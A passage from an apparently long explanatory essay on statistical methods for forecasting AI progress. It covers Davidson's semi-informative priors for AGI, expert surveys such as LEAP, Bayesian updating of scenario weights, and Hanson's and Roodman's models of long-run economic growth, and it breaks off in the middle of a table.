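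The rule is too optimistic about the early years of AI research. Starting from 1956, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. Some of this excess optimism remains after accounting for the 64 years without success, and it inflates the forecast for 2036. The early predictions also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long one attempt lasts. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% if an attempt lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if it lasts a month.

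Davidson keeps the structure of the rule but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- the first-trial probability *f*, which is the chance that the first attempt succeeds;
- the number of virtual successes *v*, which controls how firmly the forecaster holds to *f* as failures accumulate;
- the regime start-time, which is the date from which failures count;
- the trial definition, which is the amount of time or effort that makes up one attempt.

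The update works by counting. The forecaster begins as if they had already seen *v* successes in v/f attempts, a success rate of *f*. After *n* real failures there are still *v* successes, but in v/f + n attempts, so the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

p = v / (v/f + n) = 1 / (1/f + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *f* is 1/2 and *v* is 1. Davidson's central inputs are an *f* of 1/300, one virtual success, a start in 1956 and trials of one year. After 64 failures,

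p = 1 / (300 + 64) = 1/364,

or about 0.27% a year. The yearly chance falls slightly with each further failure, and over the 16 years to 2036 the total comes to 16/379, or 4.2%. In 1956 the same inputs would have given 5.1% for a period of that length. Sixty-four years without AGI therefore lower the forecast by only about a sixth. Someone who thinks AGI by 2036 is far less likely than this must have expected it to be extraordinarily hard from the start.

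Most of the result depends on *f*, which Davidson based on four reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | What it suggests for *f* | His view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
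| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | About ten, of which he expects fewer than 0.5 to arrive in ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two cases in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved per year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

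The first class contains only successes, and he tried to correct for this in the conservative figure. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His preferred range for *f*, from 1/1000 to 1/100, gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, mistakenly gives *f* itself as 4%, twelve times the central value.

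Defining a trial as a calendar year doesn't reflect how quickly a field is growing, so Davidson also tried two other definitions. Defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far raises the central estimate to 8%, and defining it as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system raises it to 15%. He gave the three definitions equal initial weight and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate is 8%, with low and high cases of 1% and 18%.

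One input to that figure is out of date. The central case assumes the most expensive training run will cost $1 billion in 2036. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and at the 3.5× annual growth on Epoch's dashboard, costs would pass $1 billion in less than five years. Trials defined by computation have therefore come much faster than Davidson assumed, and his method would now give a higher probability.

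### Whether a "first trial" means anything

Critics of the framework object that nobody in 1956 made a self-contained attempt at AGI that could have succeeded or failed. They add that the chance of success cannot have been constant, because researchers in the early decades lacked the tools to build AGI.

Davidson answers the first complaint by choosing *f* and the trial length together. A forecaster might decide that a new field has a 10% chance of reaching its goal in its first 20 years. With one virtual success, that implies an *f* of about 1/180 for yearly trials or about 1/2,160 for monthly ones, and the two give nearly the same later predictions. With yearly trials, an *f* of 1/300 then expresses a belief in an even chance of success within 299 years, so the forecaster never has to picture a first trial.

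He replies to the second complaint that the forecaster can start counting from a later date or treat AGI as several separate achievements, all of them necessary. Requiring several achievements makes early success very unlikely. But if the chance of AGI over the first hundred years stays at 25%, some of the probability lost from the early years moves to later decades, and the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred.

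This works only if the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. In another of his calculations, three independent achievements remain incomplete after 64 years. Even with an *f* of 1/2 for each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is 0.8%.

The replies deal reasonably well with what a trial means. A more serious limitation, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the framework uses only the fact that AGI has not arrived. If it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, six more years of failure will have lowered the estimated yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370, despite the progress AI systems made in that time. The result is best treated as a starting weight, to be revised using what is known about AI itself.

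### Turning a date into a weight

Forecasters can apply the same formula to other events whose timing is deeply uncertain, including one that would start a new rate of progress, such as AI taking over all AI research. The chance that the event happens within the forecast period then becomes the scenario's weight. Forecasters could also base *f* on past changes in the growth rate of the world economy, though there have been very few.

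The forecaster has to allow for the event happening without changing the rate of progress. If it would speed up progress only half the time, the scenario gets half the event's probability. Each simulation run also needs a start date as well as a scenario, because the new rate applies only after the event. Suppose the event has a 10% chance of happening within ten years and is equally likely in each of them. If it happens, the new rate applies for about five years of the decade on average. If that rate is three times the old one, the decade contains about 20 years of progress at the old pace, whereas a model that applied the fast rate from the beginning would count 30.

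The formula works poorly for events with a known deadline or clear advance signs, such as the limit on the length of training runs. For these events, a forecaster should enter the expected date directly into the model.

### Asking experts

Experts can consider evidence that Davidson's framework leaves out. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. One of its questions describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

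*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, first presented the average answers as probabilities, including a 28% chance of slow progress. The institute changed the wording after a reader objected. In the corrected version, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that the world best matches the rapid scenario, and 28% will choose the slow one.

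An expected share of votes is, strictly, the chance that a randomly chosen panelist will pick a scenario, which is different from the probability that the panel as a whole will pick it. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and everyone else "moderate", the average answer would still be 23%, but nobody would expect the panel as a whole to pick the rapid scenario.

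A newer survey asks for probabilities directly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave the chance that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best overall match for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. Software engineering shows how the three scenarios differ:

- **Slow:** AI can handle half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day.
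- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all freelance jobs that take five days.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses every freelance software engineer, and most people at most other cognitive and physical tasks.

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people, even if few people use it. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and kept 121 in the final sample, so the answers come from a small and self-selected group. They reweighted the economists because those in the sample were younger and more often European than those invited. The superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

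| Group | People | Slow: average | Slow: middle half of answers | Moderate: middle half | Rapid: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 39% | 17–60% | 32–65% | 7–20% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 38% | 17–60% | 30–60% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45% | 30–66% | 30–55% | 5–15% |
| General public | 401 | 41% | 20–60% | 30–55% | 5–25% |

The mean probability of rapid progress was 14.0% among economists, 12.6% among superforecasters and 18.1% among the public. A few high answers can raise these means. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

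People within each group disagree much more than the groups do. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. In the invented example from the previous section, moving 0.13 of probability, the gap between those answers, from the trend scenario to the fast one would add about 0.09 to the chance that progress more than doubles its pace. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found similar disagreement across all the questions in LEAP's first surveys. About half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

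These answers need adjusting before they can serve as weights for progress rates. The scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030, not growth rates, and "best match" also covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the US economy to grow by only 3.3% a year in the late 2020s. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, with world output doubling in a year, would need a much smaller weight than 14%.

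METR's pilot study *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast. This question is closer to what a forecaster needs, because the answer can be used directly in a model as the probability that *M*, the future pace divided by the past pace, exceeds 3. LEAP has also moved towards questions about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers a survey that asked when rapid progress would arrive, which suits forecasts with horizons other than 2030.

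Survey weights can also go out of date quickly. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, was about 2.5 hours in 2025. At its recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, it would reach an eight-hour working day about seven months later, in 2026. The slow-progress scenario describes the same ability in 2030, so the 39% that economists gave it now looks too high, even though benchmark tasks are tidier than freelance jobs and the survey's standard for cost and reliability is strict.

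The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks in an earlier study. This also justifies moving some weight towards faster scenarios, but three benchmarks are too few to determine how much.

### Counting simulation runs

A forecaster with a model can run it thousands of times with different inputs and weight each scenario by the share of runs that end in it. Tadepalli's model produced a software intelligence explosion in 49% of runs, but he declined to treat that figure as a probability.

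His caution was justified, because the share of draws that meet a condition depends on the ranges the modeller chose. With his central estimate of 1.07, about 56% of draws meet the efficiency condition, which requires a ratio above 1. The two alternative treatments of the data described earlier change that share to about 70% (with a central estimate of 1.26) or 31% (with 0.80). The simulated share therefore still depends on a judgement about how to treat the data.

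If the centre stays at 1.07 and the spread doubles on a logarithmic scale, 53% of draws still meet the condition, so widening the range does not make this share a more cautious estimate. A share near one half may therefore mean only that the central estimate is near the threshold and that the modeller knows very little about the true value.

The share also takes for granted that the equations are right. A forecaster can allow for error by treating the model as one source among others:

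P(fast) = P(model right) × share of fast runs + P(model wrong) × P(fast if the model is wrong).

If a fast scenario occurs in 49% of a model's runs, someone who gives the model 60% weight and would otherwise give the scenario a 15% probability arrives at 0.60 × 0.49 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.35. Running the model more times cannot supply the 60% or the 15%. Modellers change their equations as well as their inputs, as the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model did in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

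### Updating the weights

The weights should change as evidence arrives, whatever their source. Davidson gives the example of someone who puts equal weight on two theories about a button, one that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound and the other that the button never makes a sound. If they never change the weights, they give each press a 25% chance of a sound, so the chance of three silent presses is 0.75³, or 42%. But they also gave the second theory a 50% chance, so three silent presses must be at least 50% likely. They can avoid the contradiction only by shifting weight towards the second theory after each silent press.

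He applied this to his own inputs. If a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the weights after 64 years without AGI would be 7%, 36% and 56%, because such a long wait was very unlikely under the most optimistic value. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights stayed fixed.

The general method is Bayes' rule. The forecaster multiplies each scenario's weight by the probability of the evidence under that scenario, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the forecaster in the invented example learns for certain that the pace has more than doubled, the weights and chances from the previous section give

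weight of fast = (0.30 × 0.72) / (0.15 × 0 + 0.55 × 0.022 + 0.30 × 0.72) ≈ 0.95.

The fast scenario gains so much probability because this outcome is 32 times as likely under it as under the trend scenario. But measurements of the pace of AI progress are imprecise. Whitfill and colleagues' interval for annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, 1.9× to 37×, corresponds to a standard error of about 0.19 in log₁₀ *M*. If a new rate and an old one are each measured with that standard error, the comparison between them has a standard error of about 0.27.

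Measurement error widens the range of readings expected under each scenario. If the error has a standard deviation of τ, the measured value of log₁₀ *M* has a variance of σ² + τ² instead of σ². When τ is 0.30, errors of a factor of two in either direction are common. The chance of a reading above 2 then rises from 2.2% to 18% under the trend scenario, but falls only from 72% to 66% under the fast scenario. Such a reading is therefore 3.6 times as likely under the fast scenario as under the trend scenario, down from 32 times.

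| Standard error of log₁₀ *M* | Stall | Trend | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any measurement | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0 (exact) | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Noisy data also make the final probabilities depend more on the starting weights. If the forecaster had started from the economists' averages, very roughly matching slow, moderate and rapid progress to stall, trend and fast, the fast scenario would have started at 0.14. An exact observation would raise it to 0.91, close to the 0.95 in the original example, but a reading with an error of 0.30 would raise it only to 0.51, compared with 0.66 in the original example. Current measurements are poor enough that the choice of a survey, a reference class or a simulation as the source of the starting weights still matters a good deal.

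A year without acceleration is even weaker evidence against the fast scenario if that scenario allows for a late start. If the speed-up is equally likely to begin in any of the next ten years, one year at the old pace lowers the scenario's weight only from 0.30 to 0.28. Five such years would lower it to 0.18.

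## When there are too few past cases

A fast scenario needs a rate as well as a weight. Forecasters usually base a very high rate on the history of the world economy, whose growth sped up enormously after people began farming and again with the industrial revolution. Those who think AI could bring another such jump, including the MTAIR project, estimate its size partly from these two events. Economic history is therefore a good test of how much forecasters can learn from a reference class with very few members.

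### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known analysis is Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, last revised December 2000). It uses 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had worked out early output from population figures.

Hanson described this history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. To join two modes with outputs *x* and *y*, he used the formula

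total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

If *a* is 1, the outputs add up. A large *a* makes the economy switch abruptly to the faster mode, and an *a* near 0 makes the transition slow. In his best fit, *a* is 2.4 for the start of farming, which displaced hunting quite sharply, and 0.094 for industry, which developed alongside farming and improved it.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output the mode added |
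|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246× | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144× | more than 9.2 so far |

World output doubled about every 15 years in the twentieth century. Hanson's model gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, a rate world output has never reached, because it treats the shift to industry as only half complete. His later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, gives both versions. Industry grew about 60 times as fast as farming on the observed figure and 150 times as fast on the modelled one.

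To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that the speed-up at every transition comes from the same distribution. If the next speed-up equals one of the earlier ones, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson called this "remarkably precise" in the May 2000 draft. In the abstract of the December version, he wrote more cautiously that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

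He also refitted the model using only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output actually grew 37-fold. The new doubling time of 6.4 years was almost right, but the date of the transition was 40 years late, so he trusted the rates more than the timing. The test is weaker than it looks because industry was already well established in 1900. Nobody has shown that one could have predicted the size of the industrial transition from the farming transition alone.

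### What two speed-ups can support

The two speed-ups are close together, which makes the forecast look more certain than it is. Suppose a forecaster has *n* past speed-ups and takes their logarithms. If *m* is the average of the logarithms and *s* their standard deviation, the range that should contain the next one 95% of the time is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

The 1 under the square root stands for the scatter of the next case, and the 1/n for the error in the average. The multiplier *t* allows for the error in *s* and depends on the degrees of freedom, here n − 1. It is 1.96 with plenty of data, but 12.7 with two cases, which give only one degree of freedom.

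The base-ten logarithms of 246 and 144 are 2.39 and 2.16, so *m* is 2.28 and *s* is 0.1644. The range is

2.28 ± 12.71 × 0.1644 × 1.225 = 2.28 ± 2.56,

which means a speed-up of anywhere from 0.52× to 68,000×. Starting from a doubling time of 6.3 years, the central forecast is a doubling every 12 days, but the range runs from 49 minutes to 12 years. The slow end isn't a speed-up at all.

The multiplier has to be this large because two numbers can be close by chance. If the true standard deviation were one order of magnitude, two draws would still be as close together as Hanson's about 13% of the time.

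The same formula gives a 50% chance that the next speed-up is between about 120× and 300×, and a 90% chance that it is between 10× and 3,500×. Someone who accepts the assumptions can therefore expect the next speed-up to be large, but has very little idea how large.

A few more cases would narrow the range a lot. Five invented speed-ups of 115, 150, 190, 240 and 300 have almost the same average and spread as Hanson's two, but their 95% range is only about 60× to 600×. The table keeps Hanson's average and spread and varies the number of cases.

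| Number of cases | Multiplier *t* | 95% range for the next speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.52× to 68,000× |
| 3 | 4.3 | 29× to 1,200× |
| 5 | 2.8 | 60× to 600× |
| 10 | 2.3 | 77× to 460× |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 90× to 400× |

Most of the improvement comes with the third case. After about five, further cases add little, because the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from natural variation among the speed-ups.

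The calculation assumes that the cases are independent draws from one process and that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Both assumptions are doubtful here. Industry grew out of farming societies, so its speed-up may depend on theirs. The class also leaves out small changes, because a modest rise in growth would not count as a new mode. This biases the forecast upwards.

The speed-ups are uncertain too. Only two of the 54 data points are older than 10,000 BCE. They put the population at about 10,000 two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. That is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one every 221,000 years, and these two figures nearly determine the doubling time of the hunting mode. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) reports that the second figure seems to contain an arithmetical error. The area and population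 density behind it multiply to 9.65 million, more than twice the 4 million people he assumes for 10,000 BCE.

Hanson's results also changed between drafts. A March 2000 mailing-list reply, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Finney, 2000), quoted a version in which the hunting mode doubled every 130,000 years and both speed-ups were about 144×. The next table applies the same formula to that draft and to several other choices.

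| Cases used | Speed-ups | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 draft | 246, 144 | 189× | 0.52× to 68,000× |
| The same, with the observed 15-year doubling for industry | 246, 61 | 122× | 0.00002× to 600 million× |
| Hanson's alternative model, a plain sum of four modes | 267, 15, 3.9 | 25× | 0.0005× to 1.2 million× |
| May 2000 draft plus the earlier growth of animal brains | 152, 246, 144 | 175× | 40× to 760× |
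| March 2000 draft | 144, 144 | 144× | almost no width |

The last row is the most misleading, because the formula gives near-certainty when two uncertain numbers happen to agree. The plain sum of four modes fits the data almost as well as the preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, yet its central speed-up is about an eighth as large. Adding animal brains narrows the range sharply, but Hanson himself says they are not directly comparable with economic output.

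### Separate modes or one long acceleration

Some researchers deny that there were separate modes at all. In their view, growth has been accelerating throughout history because a larger economy supports more people and more research, and one person's idea can benefit everyone. The growth rate then rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here *Y* is world output, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures the strength of the feedback. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, as in a software intelligence explosion with *r* above 1, and output reaches infinity on a finite date.

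Roodman fitted a version of this equation to world output since 10,000 BCE. He added depreciation and random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention could shift everything that followed. His preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling would take about 68% as long as the last. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doubling would take about 13 years and the one after it about 9. All future doublings, including those two, would take about 41 years in total.

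His full model is faster still, with a median date of 2047 for infinite output. His plainer account for Open Philanthropy gives that date a margin of 16 years either way. He doesn't expect infinite output, because physical limits and delays in spreading new technology would prevent it. He reads the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse.

The equation follows the broad shape of history well, and most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its simulated histories. It does worse around the industrial revolution. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and repeating the test for 1870 and 1913 gave similarly high percentiles. Since 1960, growth has fallen increasingly short of the model's predictions. We would expect such runs of errors in one direction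 if growth had jumped to a new rate and stayed there.

The explosion date also depends on which data the model is fitted to. Including estimates from before 10,000 BCE moves it to 2041. Using population instead of output moves it to 2175, because birth rates have fallen. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found similar instability with a simpler curve. That curve put the explosion between 1700 and 2000 when fitted to the years 0 to 500, and around 2100 when fitted to the years 500 to 1000.

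In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced one widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He argued that the figures give almost no support for a long acceleration before the industrial revolution, and that a single transition around that time fits them at least as well.

Paul Christiano, who defended the continuous view in reply, accepted much of this criticism. His arithmetic shows how much the early evidence depends on uncertain population estimates. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100. That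 is much more plausible, and the evidence of acceleration largely disappears.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in direct proportion to the size of the economy (a *B* of 1), when a *B* between 0 and 1 also leads to an explosion, only more gradually. This is a strong reply, because Garfinkel's own regression on population up to 1700 gave an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range rules out 1, but not steady exponential growth or a feedback nearly as strong as Roodman's.

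Christiano's main argument for continuous acceleration is simplicity. Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers and Roodman's has four, so Hanson's should fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano also thinks people believe in separate revolutions mostly because of the stories historians tell, which he trusts no more than the early population figures. Garfinkel gives these stories more weight, pointing out that foraging, farming and industrial societies differed in energy, transport, education and institutions, and that several of these changed within the same few centuries.

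For a forecaster today, the two views differ most in how they treat recent history. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, output per person in the leading economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration. Steady growth is normal within a mode, so it gives little evidence about when the next transition will come. But it is an anomaly if growth accelerates continuously, and each further decade of it is evidence against the continuous model.

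Neither view makes a large increase in growth implausible, as the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky points out in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. He sees no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, and treats Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess if they do.

### How long the present mode might last

In an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, Ege Erdil estimated the chance that the next speed-up comes soon, which even a perfect estimate of the speed-up itself would not give. He measured each mode's length in doublings of output, because the modes differ enormously in years but much less in doublings. His figures, also from Hanson, are 8.9 doublings for hunting and 7.5 for farming. The industrial mode has lasted about 10 so far.

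His preferred model assumes that a mode has the same chance of ending during each doubling, however long it has already lasted. That chance is unknown, so he started from a standard prior that favours no particular value and updated it on the three figures, which add up to 26.4. The chance that the present mode survives at least *d* more doublings is then

(26.4 / (26.4 + d))².

The formula gives a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings, or about 40 years at recent growth rates, and a 29% chance within five. Erdil also mentions a median wait of about seven doublings, which assumes a fixed 10% chance per doubling. Allowing for uncertainty about that chance raises the median to about 11.

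He then asked how strong the evidence from AI would have to be to overcome this prior. Evidence about six times as likely when a transition is near as when it is not would raise the probability from 14% to 50%. He thought the evidence fell well short of that. His judgement predates reasoning models and is out of date, but the factor of six is still a useful benchmark. He also estimated a chance of about 65% that AI would cause the next transition if one came within a century.

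A commenter objected that two events are too few to make a series. Calling farming and industry "phases" implies that they follow a common law, but they may have had quite different causes, and two events can be equally important without being equally predictable.

Erdil agreed that the evidence was thin, but argued that every forecast needs some model. Assuming growth will stay at 3% forever is also a model, he said, and it has a poor record over thousands of years. He did not claim that the modes shared a mechanism, and used only the number of doublings in each. He also partly conceded that the modes might not be distinct, after Christiano showed him figures in which British growth rose more gradually than he had thought.

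His answer justifies giving a new growth mode some probability, but not much confidence in the 14%, because one more or one fewer past transition would change that figure substantially. If the formula counted one transition over the same 26.4 doublings, the exponent would be 1 instead of 2, and the chance of a new mode within two doublings would be 7%. With three transitions, it would be 20%.

### Many series, few cases

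Collecting more data about the same events does not make up for a shortage of cases. Hanson's 54 data points contain only two transitions. Other long-run series add less information than their number suggests, because their compilers used the same sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background report for William MacAskill's book, notes that the best-known output series, by Angus Maddison, relies heavily before 1500 on a population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman uses the same atlas. He observes that published estimates of past population rarely differ by more than 30%, and attributes this to authors copying and adjusting one another's figures.

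A short formula shows how much such overlap costs. Suppose a forecaster averages *n* series, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. Then

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Independent series would give a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent cases:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten series with a correlation of 0.5 between them are worth 1.8 independent cases, and with a correlation of 0.8 they are worth 1.2. Adding more series hardly helps, because the effective number of cases can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so even a thousand series with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent cases.

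The same problem affects records of AI progress. Training compute, benchmark scores and time horizons have all risen during one investment boom. The speed-up that Epoch AI found in three of four capability measures coincided with the first reasoning models, so it is closer to one case than to three as evidence of how large accelerations in AI usually are. Treating ten benchmark trends as ten independent cases would cut the multiplier *t* from 12.7 to 2.3 without adding any information about other periods.

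Additional cases have to come from places or times that did not influence each other. Economic historians could in principle compare continents before they were in regular contact. Roodman considered this, but Eurasia dominates the world totals, so its series is almost the same as the global one. For the Americas, the McEvedy and Jones atlas has estimates for only seven dates up to 1500, and Roodman also judged the African series too short and uncertain.

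### What a forecaster can do

One remedy is to borrow information from a wider class. The two transitions can supply the centre of the forecast while a larger set of growth changes supplies the spread, much as the technology cost series earlier supplied the size of forecast errors. Suppose the wider class has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, three times that of Hanson's pair. If the forecaster treats this spread as known, *t* falls to 1.96 and the range becomes

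2.28 ± 1.96 × 0.5 × 1.225 = 2.28 ± 1.20,

or about 12× to 3,000×. This is far narrower than the range from two cases alone, even though the assumed spread is larger. The gain depends entirely on the wider class being relevant. If whole economies change pace more erratically than the technologies or countries in that class, the new range is too narrow.

Another remedy is to use a distribution with wider tails, but this can change more than the extremes. Erdil repeated his calculation with a Pareto distribution, which makes very long modes much more likely. The chance of a transition within two doublings fell from 14% to about 5%, and the median wait rose from 11 doublings to about 175. An economy that doubled 175 times would be about 10⁵³ times its present size. That is physically absurd, and Erdil sensibly preferred the thinner tail. Here, considering physical limits improves the estimate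 more than another statistical adjustment would.

Averages are also useless here, because the small-sample interval gives the logarithm of the speed-up such heavy tails that the expected speed-up is infinite, whatever the past cases were. A forecaster should instead give the median and a few percentiles, and exclude speed-ups that no economy could achieve.

The remaining option is to report each reading of the record separately, as Freitas-Groff did with his reference classes for extinction.

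| Reading of the record | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Growth modes, constant chance of ending (Erdil) | 14% chance of a new mode within two doublings |
| Growth modes, Pareto distribution (Erdil) | About 5% over the same period |
| Continuous acceleration (Roodman) | Even chance of explosive growth by 2047 |
| Growth in the leading economies since 1900 (Coefficient Giving) | About 2% a year per person, with no acceleration |

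Separate results are less convenient than one distribution, but they show that the choice of reading matters more than the uncertainty within any one reading. A forecaster who needs a single distribution can still weight the rows, much as Davidson did with his priors for AGI. The table then shows readers which weights most affect the result.

None of these rows gives a progress rate for AI. Hanson's speed-ups describe the world economy, and applying them to another quantity can give absurd results. For example, if algorithmic efficiency now triples each year, shortening its doubling time by a factor of 189 would make it grow about 10⁹⁰-fold a year. The two transitions are more useful for deciding how much weight to give a scenario in which the economy changes pace. The rate of AI progress within that scenario has to come from evidence about AI, such as estimates of research automation and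 chip supply.

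## When the underlying rate is changing

The pace of AI progress seems to have changed during the few years for which anyone has measured it. Statisticians call a series non-stationary if its underlying average or spread changes over time. Most AI measures are non-stationary because they keep rising, as training compute and test scores do, and forecasters get around that by working with growth per year. Forecasting is harder when the growth rate itself has no fixed average. Farmer and Lafond's error formula assumes that the average growth rate is fixed, and so does anyone who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

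A growth rate can change in at least three ways:

- a one-time break, or structural break, in which the rate moves to a new value on some date and stays there;
- a gradual drift, in which the rate changes a little every quarter;
- feedback, in which progress alters its own rate, as when better AI speeds up AI research.

The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 looks like a break, but a growth rate can also drift because the mix of what it measures changes. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew 3× to 4× a year over that period and Anthropic's about 10×, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it rose. Suppose one company starts with a tenth of all revenue and keeps growing 10× a year,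 while the rest keeps growing 3.5×. The total grows 4.2× in the first year, 5.1× in the second, 6.6× in the third and 8.2× in the fourth. It can never grow faster than 10× a year, but that limit can't be worked out from the combined series alone.

### How much of the past to use

A forecaster who suspects a break in the trend has to decide whether to keep the earlier data. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 1 unit a quarter and now rises by 1.9. Each quarterly reading contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The forecaster has eight quarters of data from before the break and four from after it, and wants to estimate the new rate.

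The average of all twelve quarters will be about (8 × 1 + 4 × 1.9) / 12 = 1.3, which is 0.6 too low. Averaging reduces the noise to 0.8/√12 = 0.23. The root mean square error, which combines the two, is

√(0.6² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.64.

An estimate from the four new quarters alone has no bias, and averaging reduces its noise to 0.8/√4 = 0.40. Dropping the older two-thirds of the data therefore cuts the error by more than a third.

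The answer reverses if the new data are scarce and noisy. With only one new quarter and noise of 1.6, the average of all nine quarters is 0.8 too low and has noise of 0.53, for a total error of 0.96, compared with 1.6 for the new quarter alone. The forecaster does better with the full record, even knowing that most of it reflects the old rate.

For *m* old quarters, *n* new ones and noise σ, the full record gives the smaller error whenever

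size of the change < σ × √(1/m + 1/n).

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the old average and the new one. It is 0.49 in the first case and 1.70 in the second, compared with a change of 0.9 in both.

This threshold is lower than that of a statistical test, where a difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if it measures at least about two standard errors. In the first case the true difference is 1.8 standard errors, so the test result would be non-significant more than half the time, and a forecaster who waited for a significant result would usually have the worse estimate.

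Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks*, showed that including data from before a break can improve a forecast, because the reduction in noise may outweigh the added bias. The best estimation window depends on when the break happened and how big it was, which forecasters rarely know. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore proposed choosing a window by how well it would have predicted recent data, or combining forecasts from windows of different lengths.

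The table applies the second idea to the two cases. The combined forecast is a simple average of three windows: the latest 4, 8 and 12 quarters in the first case, and the latest 1, 4 and 9 in the second. The last column shows the best possible weighting of old and new data, which requires knowing the size of the change.

| Case | All data | New data only | Average of three windows | Best weighting |
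|---|---|---|---|---|
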